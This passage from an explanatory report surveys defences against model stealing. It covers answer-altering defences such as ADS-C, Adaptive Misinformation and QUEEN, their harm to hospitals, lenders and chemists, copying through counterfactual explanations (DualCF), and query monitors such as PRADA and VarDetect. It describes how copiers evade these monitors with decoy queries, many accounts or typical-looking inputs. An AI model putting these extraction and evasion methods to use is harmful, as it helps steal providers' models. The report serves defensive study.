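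*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) shows both how strong and how limited a label-preserving defence can be. It adapts Antidistillation Sampling, a defence for language models, to classifiers. For each query, the defence uses two slightly different versions of a small stand-in network to estimate how much raising each class's reported probability would harm a copy. It then multiplies each class's probability by e^(λΔ), where Δ is the estimated harm and λ is the strength of the defence, and rescales the results to add up to one.

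With one fixed strength for all queries, this damaged the original more than the copy. On CIFAR-100, a moderate setting cost the original 12.2 points and the copy 5.9, because it overturned the original's answer wherever two classes were close. ADS-C therefore calculates a separate limit for each query,

λ ≤ (gap − m) / c

for every rival class that gains on the top one. The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, c is the difference between their Δ values, and m is a small reserve of 0.05. Suppose the Δ values for the three diagnoses in the example are 0, 0.5 and 2. The third diagnosis sets the tightest limit, (1.95 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.95. At that strength the provider returns (0.415, 0.190, 0.395), and the first diagnosis stays just ahead.

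This rule cannot change the original model's accuracy. Copies trained on the altered probabilities lost 29.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. But copies trained on labels alone were more accurate than these by 29.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.1 on CIFAR-100, so a copier who switched to labels would recover almost all the lost accuracy.

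Ullah and Khojasteh accept this, and say that the aim is to remove the advantage a copier gets from having probabilities. ADS-C is therefore about as effective against an informed copier as returning only labels. Customers still receive probabilities, but these are misleading. The paper describes the loss to users as "exactly zero", which is true only for users who look at nothing but the top prediction.

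### Wrong answers for suspicious queries

To affect a copier who uses only labels, the provider has to return some wrong ones. Adaptive Misinformation is meant to give wrong labels only to copiers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that copiers often query with inputs unlike the provider's training data, such as photographs of cats for a model that identifies dog breeds. A classifier tends to be less confident about such inputs. The provider strengthens this tendency by also training the model to give all classes equal probability on unrelated images.

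When a query arrives, the protected model computes its probabilities f(x), and a second network computes another set, f̂(x). The provider has trained this second network to put as little probability as possible on the right class. The customer receives the mixture

(1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(p − τ)))

where p is the protected model's highest probability and τ a threshold that the provider sets. The factor of 1,000 makes this almost an on-off switch. If the threshold is 0.7, a query with a top probability of 0.72 gets the true output, and one with 0.68 gets the misinformation.

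The method can greatly reduce a copy's accuracy when the copier's inputs are unusual. On a model that recognised 17 kinds of flower, the copy was 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under Maximum Angular Deviation. However, the original's accuracy also fell substantially, from 98.2% to about 91%, a similar loss to that under Maximum Angular Deviation. Elsewhere, Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the copy's accuracy fell by up to 40% while the original's fell by less than 0.5%.

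Adaptive Misinformation has mixed results when the copier uses more suitable photographs. In Mazeika and colleagues' test, where the original model lost one point of accuracy, it reduced the copy's accuracy from 59.7% to 46.2% on birds, about as much as Gradient Redirection did, but only from 91.0% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10. A copier who submits real ultrasound images may be hard to distinguish from a hospital. The opposite error is more worrying for medicine, because a doctor who submits an ambiguous scan can be mistaken for a copier and given a deliberately wrong diagnosis.

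Drug discovery has the same difficulty. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes a defence for graph neural networks, which can represent molecules. The defence also assumes that a copier's queries will probably differ from the private training data, and aims to give uninformative answers to such queries. But a chemist searching for new drugs may submit unfamiliar molecules on purpose, and could receive uninformative answers too.

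Chen and colleagues base their defence, QUEEN, on how much of the model a customer's queries have already covered. Beforehand, the provider uses the protected model's internal representation to place every training example on a two-dimensional map, where examples of the same class form a cluster. It records each cluster's centre and the average distance d̄ of its examples from that centre. A query at distance d from the centre gets a sensitivity of

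½ erfc((d − d̄) / d̄)

where erfc is a standard function that falls smoothly from 2 to 0. The sensitivity is 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at the average distance. Queries near the centre count for more because examples from there proved more useful for training. The provider treats each new query as a small disc, larger for more sensitive queries, and adds up the share of the cluster's central area that the discs cover.

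While that share stays below a threshold, 20% in the main tests, queries in the central area get the true output. Once it passes the threshold, the provider starts to return

2 × (average prediction of several stand-in models) − (true output).

If the stand-ins make the same prediction as the copy in the example, the formula gives (0.10, 0.60, 0.30). The training step becomes (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10), the opposite of the true one, and the top diagnosis changes from the first to the second. If the formula would give a negative probability, the provider instead uses the valid output closest in direction. Queries outside the central area get altered probabilities from the start but keep their top class.

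Chen and colleagues compared QUEEN with other defences on their CIFAR-10 classifier. One of these came from *ModelGuard*, in which Tang, Dai and colleagues had criticised earlier methods for giving poor protection relative to the harm they did to customers. Below, the "simple copy" was trained on the outputs as the provider returned them. The "best copy" is the most accurate one produced by any of the copying methods Chen's team tried, some of which first estimate the original output.

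| Defence | Original | Simple copy | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.74% | 87.42% | 87.42% |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 92.74% | 86.77% | 87.45% |
| Labels only | 92.74% | 83.78% | 85.24% |
| Maximum Angular Deviation | 92.74% | 84.58% | 87.24% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 90.15% | 83.17% | 86.93% |
| ModelGuard | 92.74% | 74.88% | 85.16% |
| QUEEN | 90.01% | 10.00% | 84.24% |

QUEEN reduced the simple copy's accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Against the best copying method, it lowered the copy's accuracy by only 3.2 points and the original model's by 2.7. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that a defence that lowers both models' accuracy equally is no better than selling a worse model, and QUEEN did only slightly better than that here. Returning only labels lowered the best copy's accuracy by 2.2 points without affecting the original's, but customers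 no longer received probabilities.

The elaborate defences may still be worthwhile against a careless copier, or one who doesn't realise the provider is altering the answers. Chen and colleagues also point out that estimating the original outputs requires the copier to train many extra models, which costs money. But a provider should judge a defence by the last column, because it can't choose who tries to copy its model.

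### Why the noise must stay the same

Adding random noise is simpler than calculating a harmful alteration, but if the provider draws new noise each time, a copier can average most of it out by repeating the query. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment log-odds of 2, a probability of 0.88, and the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds. A single answer could easily be 0.73 or 0.95. If the copier sends the same payment M times and averages the log-odds, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√M. After 100 queries it is 0.1, which typically puts the estimated probability between 0.87 and 0.89.

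The remedy is to derive the noise from the query, so that the same input always gets the same answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Caliber* that a copier then learns nothing new from exact repeats. This also avoids confusing honest customers with two different results for the same scan. Maximum Angular Deviation uses a fixed stand-in, and repeating queries did not help copiers get round it.

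A copier who can produce many close variants of an input can still reduce fixed noise by averaging the answers, because each variant receives different noise. The proof also covers only the recovery of individual answers. Training a copy on thousands of different inputs smooths out some of the noise, and Wang and colleagues leave open how many queries a copier would need to train one this way.

Caliber calculates how much noise to add to reach an accuracy the provider chooses, using the typical gap between a model's two highest raw scores. Across more than 30 combinations of model and dataset, with a separate calibration for each model, the average error was between 0.6% and 1.4% of the target. The provider adds noise only for accounts it has already flagged as suspicious. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to flag accounts more freely, since a mistaken flag degrades a customer's service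 without cutting it off. But for a hospital, an unannounced fall in accuracy would probably be worse than a blocked account.

### Three defences on the gallbladder-cancer model

Raj and colleagues tested Maximum Angular Deviation, Adaptive Misinformation and Gradient Redirection on the ultrasound classifier they had copied with 5,000 queries. They could not calculate the gradients required by the defences from the full model, so they used a simplified version with 89.34% accuracy. They set the allowance ε to 0.8 for the two gradient methods and the threshold τ to 0.7 for Adaptive Misinformation. Different copiers chose their images at random, by how uncertain an early copy was about them, or for variety.

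| | No defence | Maximum Angular Deviation | Adaptive Misinformation | Gradient Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
| Copy, random images | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Copy, uncertain images | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
| Copy, varied images | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

Five of the nine copies made from defended models were more accurate than the matching copies made from undefended ones. As before, the accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of 122 images, so one image equals 0.82 percentage points. The largest gain was 11 more images classified correctly, by the copy that used varied images under Gradient Redirection. The largest loss was 16 fewer, by the copy that used random images under Adaptive Misinformation.

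Most of these differences could be due to chance. With 122 images, two equally good copies could easily differ by ten correct answers. The gains therefore do not show that a defence helped the copier, and the losses of 7, 11 and 12 images are weak evidence that one hindered it. Even the loss of 16 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is the largest of nine comparisons. The table also gives only one result for each combination, so it does not show how much a copy's accuracy would vary if the copier retrained it from a different random start.

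The harm to the original model under Maximum Angular Deviation is better established. The comparison uses the same model and the same images, with and without the alteration, so differences in training cannot affect the result. The defence turned at least 11 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. This is unsurprising, since an allowance of 0.8 is enough to overturn a diagnosis that leads by 85% to 10%. Under the other two defences, the original's losses were one image and three, too few to show whether the drop in accuracy is negligible or several percentage points.

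Adaptive Misinformation had the best balance, with the original model getting one fewer image right and the copies an average of eight fewer. It was also the only defence under which the best of the three copies got worse, getting three fewer images right. These results make it the most promising candidate for a larger test, but they are not enough to recommend it.

The test is small, but it can rule out a large and dependable effect at these settings. Maximum Angular Deviation lowered the copy's accuracy by 23 points on the bird photographs. A similar drop here would have meant about 28 fewer images classified correctly, which would have been noticeable, and none of the nine copies had a drop that large.

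The information the copiers received may explain this result. They got only labels elsewhere in the study, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did in this test. If they did, the two gradient methods could have affected the copies only by returning wrong diagnoses, which honest hospitals would also have received.

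## Limits on altering answers that people rely on

Researchers usually judge the harm from altered answers by the original model's accuracy, which depends only on the class the model scores highest. This suits an image tagger, whose customers mostly want the tag. Hospitals, lenders and chemists often act on the scores themselves, so a defence that preserves accuracy can still change which patients get further tests or which compounds a laboratory makes.

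### How a small change misses cancers

A doctor does not wait until cancer is the most likely diagnosis before referring a patient. If missing a cancer is r times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, referring is the better choice whenever

p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + r)

where p is the probability of cancer. If r is 19, the referral threshold is 5%.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's probability of cancer at 7%, and the provider's defence lowers it to 4%. The top class is still "no cancer", but the patient no longer gets a referral. In the units of the allowance ε, this change is 0.06, less than a tenth of the 0.8 that Raj and colleagues allowed in their gallbladder test.

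Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 7% probability of cancer and another 1,000 a 4% probability. This means that 7% of the first group and 4% of the second have cancer. The provider then randomly raises or lowers each patient's probability by three percentage points.

| | True probabilities | Altered probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top class | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Patients referred | 1,000 | 1,000 |
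| Cancers among those referred | 70 | 55 |
| Cancers missed | 40 | 55 |

The hospital makes the same number of referrals and finds 15 fewer cancers, but the model's accuracy does not change. The altered probabilities are also badly calibrated. Among patients given a 4% probability of cancer, 7% have it, and among those given a 7% probability, 4% have it.

The provider could restrict the defence so that it never moves an answer across a hospital's threshold, much as ADS-C prevents the top class from changing. But the provider would need to know every hospital's threshold, and a doctor who also weighs age and symptoms is in effect using a different threshold for each patient. Returning accurate but less detailed information, such as a broad risk band, would be safer.

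### Testing the product that doctors use

In the United States and the European Union, providers of diagnostic software generally need evidence that it is safe and works as intended before they can sell it. If a provider tests the model and then adds a defence that alters its output, the evidence no longer describes the product that doctors use. The provider would therefore probably have to validate the altered output. This is an inference from the purpose of the rules, which were not written with model stealing in mind.

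The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree some changes to an AI device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan, and then make them without a new marketing submission (Fox, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*). *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on these plans. A defence that makes some answers worse would be hard to reconcile with their purpose, which is to keep devices safe and effective as they change. The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a non-binding draft in July 2026.

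Defences that respond to a customer's history are especially hard to validate. QUEEN, for example, returns true answers to typical queries until a customer has covered enough of the model's range, then starts to reverse them. A test on a few hundred scans might end before this happens. A busy hospital could reach that point simply by treating many patients, and then receive worse answers than it did in the test.

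Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will also require providers of "high-risk" systems, the Act's most heavily regulated permitted category, to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, providers will have to protect these systems against attacks on confidentiality, which could include model stealing. If a provider does this by altering answers, the stated accuracy will still have to describe the answers that hospitals receive.

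In July 2026 the European Union postponed these rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new date applies to most AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Commission may also limit some duties where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. Most systems already on the market by that date will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that plans to add a defence later should check whether doing so would count as a significant change.

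### Credit decisions need reasons

A lender that refuses someone credit often has to explain why. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific main reasons, such as income too low for the amount requested. The lender does not have to say how much more income would have been enough.

EU law can require more detail. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how this right applied to an Austrian customer. A mobile operator had refused the customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

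The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It suggested that the company could do this, for example, by showing how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand it.

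A company may still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must then give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically exclude the customer's right whenever a trade secret is at stake. The ruling therefore lets a provider argue for withholding its model's parameters from customers, but it does not let the provider refuse every explanation by citing secrecy.

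Altered credit scores are hard to justify. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 600, and the provider's defence lowers someone's score from 605 to 595. The true score would not explain the refusal, so an accurate explanation would have to mention the alteration, which has nothing to do with the applicant's finances.

### Fraud detectors have more freedom

The AI Act regulates fraud detection less strictly than credit scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out how the Commission would distinguish the two, and its AI Act help site has further examples. The rules for these uses will apply from 2 December 2027.

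| Use of the AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring applicants for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Detecting forged documents in loan applications | No, if fraud detection is the main purpose |
| Checking for money laundering | No, unless the system is also meant to assess creditworthiness |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life or health insurance, with a fraud-detection feature | Yes, though a genuinely separate fraud system would fall outside |
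| Flagging suspicious applications for public benefits | Yes |

Public benefits are treated differently because a flag can delay or stop a payment someone depends on. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A bank has good reason not to tell a suspected fraudster which feature of a payment triggered the alarm. But the exception from the AI Act's high-risk category does not remove any duties under the GDPR, and inaccurate scores can still do harm. Suppose a bank blocks payments with a fraud probability above 0.90. If the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds, the bank will block a payment originally scored at 0.88 42% of the time. An honest customer may be unable to pay, and the bank's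 staff will investigate the wrong cases.

### How explanations help a copier

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, such as "you would have been approved with 2,000 more income". Formally, for an input x and a model f, it is the nearest point c with a different answer:

minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

where d measures the size of the change. The applicant learns what to improve, while a copier learns the position of a point close to the decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal. With only approvals and refusals to go on, narrowing a cut-off from a range of 50,000 in income to about 100 takes nine well-chosen queries. One exact explanation can provide the same information.

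An earlier copying method trained the copy on both the queries and their explanations. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) found that this could put the copy's decision boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a model approves applicants with incomes above 31,000, all else being equal. An applicant with 20,000 is refused and told that 32,000 would have been enough, because the explanation aims slightly beyond the boundary. A copy trained on those two points tends to put the cut-off halfway between them, at 26,000.

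With DualCF, the attacker also submits the explanation itself, the 32,000 case, as a query and learns that an income of 30,000 would have been refused. These two points are about equally far from the true boundary, so a copy trained on them puts the cut-off near 31,000. The DualCF paper proves that, for a linear model, one such pair reveals the entire boundary if the explanations give the closest possible points and can change every feature. It offers no such proof for neural networks.

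Wang and colleagues tested DualCF on small neural networks trained on five datasets: two on credit, one on Boston house prices, and two artificial. They repeated each test 100 times and compared DualCF with the earlier method and with copying from labels alone. With few queries, DualCF's copies agreed most closely with the original models on all five datasets, but its lead shrank as the number of queries grew. The results changed little when the copy had a somewhat different network layout, or when the explanations were set further beyond the boundary. This suggests that using more confident explanations would not protect a provider much.

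The tests favoured the copier. The queries came from the same dataset as the provider's training data, and in the main tests the copy had the same architecture as the original. DualCF also requests two explanations for each starting query. If the comparison counted only the starting queries, as the paper's notation suggests, some of DualCF's advantage came from the extra explanations.

A real lender can limit such requests more easily than the experiment implies. It usually has to explain a refusal to the person concerned, but it doesn't have to provide unlimited explanations for invented applications. Wang and colleagues suggest providing counterfactuals in one direction only. If a lender explained refusals but not approvals, it would block DualCF's second step and most applicants would lose little, although the earlier method would still work.

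The proposed misleading counterfactual explanations are much less suitable for credit decisions. An applicant might follow the advice, earn 2,000 more and be refused again. A false explanation would also conflict with the duty to describe the procedure actually used.

Some providers may offer explanations that the law does not require. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that tells applicants how particular answers may affect their chance of approval. Such a tool is not high-risk if it plays no part in the assessment. But if its feedback comes from the real scoring model, someone trying to copy that model can change one answer at a time and see how the feedback changes. A provider could reduce this risk by using a simpler model for general guidance and giving exact explanations only for genuine applications.

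Later research has found similar problems with other kinds of explanation. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies published between 2019 and 2024. Researchers used explanations to copy models, infer sensitive attributes and work out whose records were in the training data. The attacks worked on several types of explanation, including some in commercial use, and Allana and colleagues consider the problem far from solved.

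### Noise sends chemists after the wrong compounds

In drug discovery, the main objection to altered answers is the practical one that they can change how compounds rank. Chemists use predicted binding strengths to decide which compounds to make and test, so the ranking matters more than any single number. They often express binding strength on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference. If two compounds have predicted strengths of 8.0 and 7.7, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each prediction will reverse their order about a third of the time.

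The effect is larger when a laboratory selects a few compounds from a long list. Suppose a model scores 10,000 compounds, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the laboratory can test the top 100. If the provider adds the same noise, about 47 of the 100 selected compounds will be ones that the true scores would have excluded. The average true score of the selected compounds will fall by about 0.28 units, so they will bind roughly half as strongly.

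This loss occurs even if the model's individual predictions are often wrong. As long as the predictions are right on average, a shortlist picked from the top of the unaltered ranking will on average contain stronger binders than one picked after noise is added.

Chemists would find the damage hard to detect. When a compound fails, they are likely to blame ordinary prediction error, and they never test the good compounds that the noise pushed down the list. The noise has to be the same each time a query is repeated, or a copier could average it out, but this also prevents honest chemists from removing it that way. Rounding the scores to one decimal place would do less harm, because it only creates ties between compounds with almost equal scores, but it would also hinder a copier less.

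### Unusual cases are not always suspicious

A provider could spare most customers by adding noise only for unusual inputs or for accounts it does not trust. But in medicine and drug discovery, an unusual input is weak evidence of dishonesty. A rare disease or a scan from an unfamiliar machine may look unlike anything in the training data. Chemists often look for new types of molecule because the familiar ones have already failed or belong to competitors.

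Even a fairly good detector would mostly flag honest users' queries if copiers were rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 queries come from a copier, and the detector flags 90% of these but only 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 900 of the copier's queries and 4,950 honest ones, so 85% of the altered answers would go to honest customers.

These mistakes would also repeatedly affect the same kinds of patient, which average accuracy can hide. If a disease affects one in 200 of the patients scanned, a model could misdiagnose every patient who has it and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. A provider considering such a defence should therefore measure its effect separately for rare diseases and under-represented groups of patients. The same concern applies to watermark triggers, the inputs for which a watermarked classifier gives a secretly chosen answer.

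When an input lies outside the model's tested range, the provider can say so and decline to answer. A copier then gets no prediction, while a doctor can order another test and a chemist can use another method. Declining is often good practice anyway, because models tend to be less reliable on such inputs. A refusal shows the copier roughly where the model's range ends, but it gives an honest customer no false information.

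Adding noise only to the answers given to untrusted accounts is easier to justify, provided that nobody uses those answers to make important decisions. For example, a drug-discovery company could offer a free trial with noisy predictions and tell users how large the noise typically is. It would not have to reveal the noise added to any particular answer, and users could judge whether the service was useful without relying on its exact rankings.

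Secretly adding noise to the answers a working hospital receives is much harder to justify than suspending its account, even if the account looks suspicious. The hospital would notice a suspension and could turn to another service or rely on its own doctors. It might not notice that the probabilities had become less accurate, and would keep using them for patients. A provider of medical models can usually check who its customers are before giving them access, and can investigate or suspend an account if its queries later suggest copying.

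## Spotting a copier from one account's queries

A provider can use a query monitor to spot suspicious accounts. The monitor records some feature of each query, such as when it arrived, what the input looked like or which class the model returned. From these records it calculates a score for the account and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The provider may then question, slow down, limit or suspend the account, degrade its answers or ask a member of staff to review it.

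A copier is hard to spot because it sends inputs and receives answers, as every customer does. A monitor can only look for side effects of copying, such as too many queries, inputs unlike other customers', or inputs that resemble each other in an unnatural way.

### Limits on the number of queries

The simplest monitor counts queries and stops an account that sends too many. RAND rates copying as relatively easy when a provider has no such limits or access controls.

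A daily query limit is most effective against copiers who lack suitable data. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), copying a small image classifier takes fewer than 10,000 queries with the right kind of images, up to 50,000 with unrelated photographs, and between 2 and 20 million with artificially generated images. Sending 2 million queries would take 18 years at 300 a day.

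The same limit would barely delay someone with good data. Raj and colleagues copied the gallbladder-cancer model with 5,000 queries, which a hospital sending 300 scans a day would reach in 17 days. It would reach the 1,500 queries used to copy CheXagent in five days. To make 5,000 queries take a year, the provider would have to allow fewer than 14 a day, less than a twentieth of what this hospital needs for its patients.

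A dishonest hospital could train a copy on the answers it receives in its ordinary work. It would not have to send any extra scans, so its queries would look like those of any other hospital.

Atli and colleagues conclude that rate limits slow copying but don't prevent it. They also consider making customers pay in advance for a large block of queries, say more than 100,000. This would make opening many accounts expensive, but would also exclude small customers.

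A query limit is more useful for deciding when to question an account's use than for blocking queries. If a clinic with two ultrasound machines submits 2,000 scans overnight, the provider should ask why, even if the contract allows that many.

### PRADA: the distances between queries

The best-known early monitor comes from *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018). It examines how an account's queries relate to one another, so the provider does not have to know in advance what a copier's images look like. For each new query, PRADA works as follows:

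1. The model classifies the input, and the monitor compares it with stored queries from the same account that received the same class.
2. The monitor records the distance to the nearest of these. For images, this is the ordinary geometric distance, calculated from the differences between corresponding pixels.
3. It stores the new input for later comparisons only if that distance is large enough. The cut-off is the average of the distances already recorded for stored inputs, minus one standard deviation, so near-duplicates do not fill the memory.
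4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest follow a bell curve.
5. If the fit is worse than a threshold δ, it raises an alarm.

The reasoning is that distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and distances between honest queries should too. Many copying methods of the time started with a few real images and made more by altering them by a fixed amount, so the same distance appeared again and again.

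PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍₁₎, x₍₂₎ and so on are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and the aᵢ are fixed constants that describe how an ordered sample from a bell curve is spaced. W is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve and lower when they do not.

Five distances are too few for a real test, but they show how it works. Distances of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 give a W of 0.999. If a copier sends four slightly altered versions of earlier images and one new image, the distances might be 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10. W then falls to 0.55, well below the thresholds of 0.87 to 0.96 that the PRADA team tried.

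On a model that read handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caused no false alarms among the simulated honest customers. It took 120 and 130 queries to catch two copying methods that sent 100 real images and then altered ones. It took 5,560 queries to catch a method that began with random images, but that method was also slow to learn anything.

Even the early alarms came after the copier had learned a lot. With the stronger of the two image-altering methods, a copy trained on only the 100 real images agreed with the original on 82.9% of test images. About 100,000 more queries would have raised that to 97.9%. A model that recognised traffic signs was harder to copy, and agreement was only 32.0% before the copier began sending altered images.

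The traffic-sign model also showed how much the choice of threshold depends on honest customers' habits. A threshold of 0.87 caused no false alarms, but one copying method went undetected. Raising the threshold to 0.94 let the monitor detect that method after 440 queries, but it also caused many false alarms for customers who sent several photographs of the same sign as they approached it, as a car's camera would. Juuti and colleagues excluded these customers when they calculated a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at 0.94.

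Medical images often come in sequences in which neighbouring images are nearly identical, such as the frames of an ultrasound video or the slices of a CT scan. A hospital that submitted them one at a time could produce the same clusters of small distances between queries as a copier.

### How PRADA has fared since

Attacks such as Knockoff nets, described earlier, soon made altered images less necessary. They send ordinary photographs, and the distances between these look natural. *D-ADD* (2025) compares PRADA's distance histograms for honest queries and for this kind of copying, and concludes that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting it.

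PRADA's original rule did no better on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied it to queries sent to language models. It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. After they adapted the rule and recalibrated it on honest text, it caught 77.8% of the batches that came entirely from a copier and falsely flagged 7.3% of honest batches.

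An informed copier can also hide altered images among decoys chosen to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten extra queries for each useful one, and found suitable decoys hard to make. A copier can also defeat PRADA by spreading the queries over enough accounts, because PRADA examines each account separately.

Nobody has reported running PRADA on the gallbladder copier's queries. All 5,000 were real ultrasound frames, which suggests that PRADA would have trouble detecting the copying. If it did raise an alarm, it would probably be because frames from the same video are similar, and a hospital's queries might raise an alarm for the same reason.

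### Inputs unlike the usual data

Another kind of monitor compares queries with the data the provider expects. Atli and colleagues placed a filter in front of their image classifiers and trained it to separate the images each classifier was meant to receive from everyday photographs. For the model that graded diabetic eye disease, the filter caught 99% of a copier's photographs and accepted 99% of genuine retinal images. For a model that recognised 256 kinds of everyday object, the filter caught 63% of the copier's photographs and wrongly rejected 44% of the honest images, because the copier's photographs and the honest images looked alike.

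With a false-alarm rate of one per cent, a hospital sending 300 retinal images a day would have about three flagged daily, so it is better to judge an account by a run of queries than by a single one. Among 100 queries, an honest hospital would typically have one flagged and this copier 99, which would make them easy to tell apart.

VarDetect, from *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), examines a series of queries from one account. A neural network first compresses each image into 32 numbers. The provider trains this network to place the provider's own images in one region and noisy versions of them in another, so training requires no examples of a copier's queries. VarDetect then compares the account's last 100 queries with the training data and repeats the comparison as new queries arrive. It sends alarms to the provider's security staff, and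 different thresholds can trigger alarms of different severity.

The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form it is

(average similarity within group A) + (average similarity within group B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If images are as similar across the groups as within them, say 0.6 on average, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If the account's images average 0.8 similarity to each other but 0.5 to the training data, the result is 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.4.

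Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on images of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. With a suitable threshold, it accepted honest customers, including those who sent images of classes the model had never seen, and caught copiers who used random images, altered images or unrelated photographs. But they assumed that a copier had little or no data like the provider's. Atli and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, and that their own filter would do no better than guessing if a copier had such data. *MISLEADER* (2025) notes that most defences still depend on this assumption.

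Liu and colleagues used the same statistic on text in 2026, with better results than PRADA. Their monitor converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a batch of 1,500 queries with earlier queries from honest users. It sets the threshold for flagging a batch by comparing honest batches with each other. Across 14 pairings of copiers and honest users, it caught every batch that came entirely from a copier and flagged 0.3% of honest batches. With batches of 100 queries, it still caught nearly all pure copying, but it was almost useless when only a tenth of the queries came from a copier.

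One of the copiers asked a language model systematic questions about medicine, while the honest users asked medical questions in ordinary conversation. This copier was among the easier ones to detect, so sharing a subject with honest users does not always hide a copier. A copier could still sometimes avoid suspicion by choosing more typical queries. In a test on film reviews, this lowered detection when copying made up only 5% of the batch, but also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

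The monitor would probably flag more than 0.3% of honest batches in commercial use. The honest test queries were kept separate from those the monitor had learned from, but both were random samples from the same collections. Real customers differ from the average. A children's hospital sends different scans from a cancer centre, and either could look suspicious when compared with the combined traffic of all hospitals. Comparing each hospital's queries with its own past queries would help, but a customer who copies from the first day has no honest queries to compare with. The past queries must also contain none from copiers. When copiers had supplied 5% of them, the monitor flagged 62.7% of honest batches.

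### Estimating how much a customer has learned

A provider could estimate what a customer can build from the answers, rather than judge how the queries look. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that does this for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. The monitor trains its own tree on each account's queries and answers, then checks how well that tree classifies a set of examples supplied by the provider.

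It measures this with entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of examples in class i. Entropy is 1 bit for an even mixture of two classes and 0 when all the examples belong to one class. The information gain of a tree is the entropy of the examples before sorting, minus the average entropy of the groups it sorts them into. The account's extraction status is then

100 × (information gain of the account's tree) / (information gain of the provider's tree).

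Suppose the examples are 50 fraudulent and 50 legitimate payments, and the provider's tree separates them perfectly, which gives a gain of 1 bit. The account's tree produces two groups of 50, each 90% pure. Each group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits and the extraction status is 53%. Yet that tree classifies 90% of the payments correctly. A provider that set its warning threshold at 80% would get no warning about this account.

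The status also rises for honest customers. After a year of genuine payments, a bank may hold enough answers to build a good copy, even if it has no intention of doing so. The PRADA paper notes that the study did not measure false alarms, which might be common because an honest customer can explore much of a model's range. The status measures a customer's opportunity to copy the model, so it might be useful for deciding which accounts deserve a closer look or, as Kesarwani and colleagues suggest, for setting prices.

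The method did not carry over directly to neural networks, where training a new copy for every account would take a lot of computation. QUEEN, the defence that alters answers once a customer has covered enough of the model's range, is a more recent version of the same idea.

### Making informative queries expensive

Dziedzic and colleagues make a customer's computer spend time solving a puzzle before it receives an answer. The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the account's queries appear to have revealed about the model.

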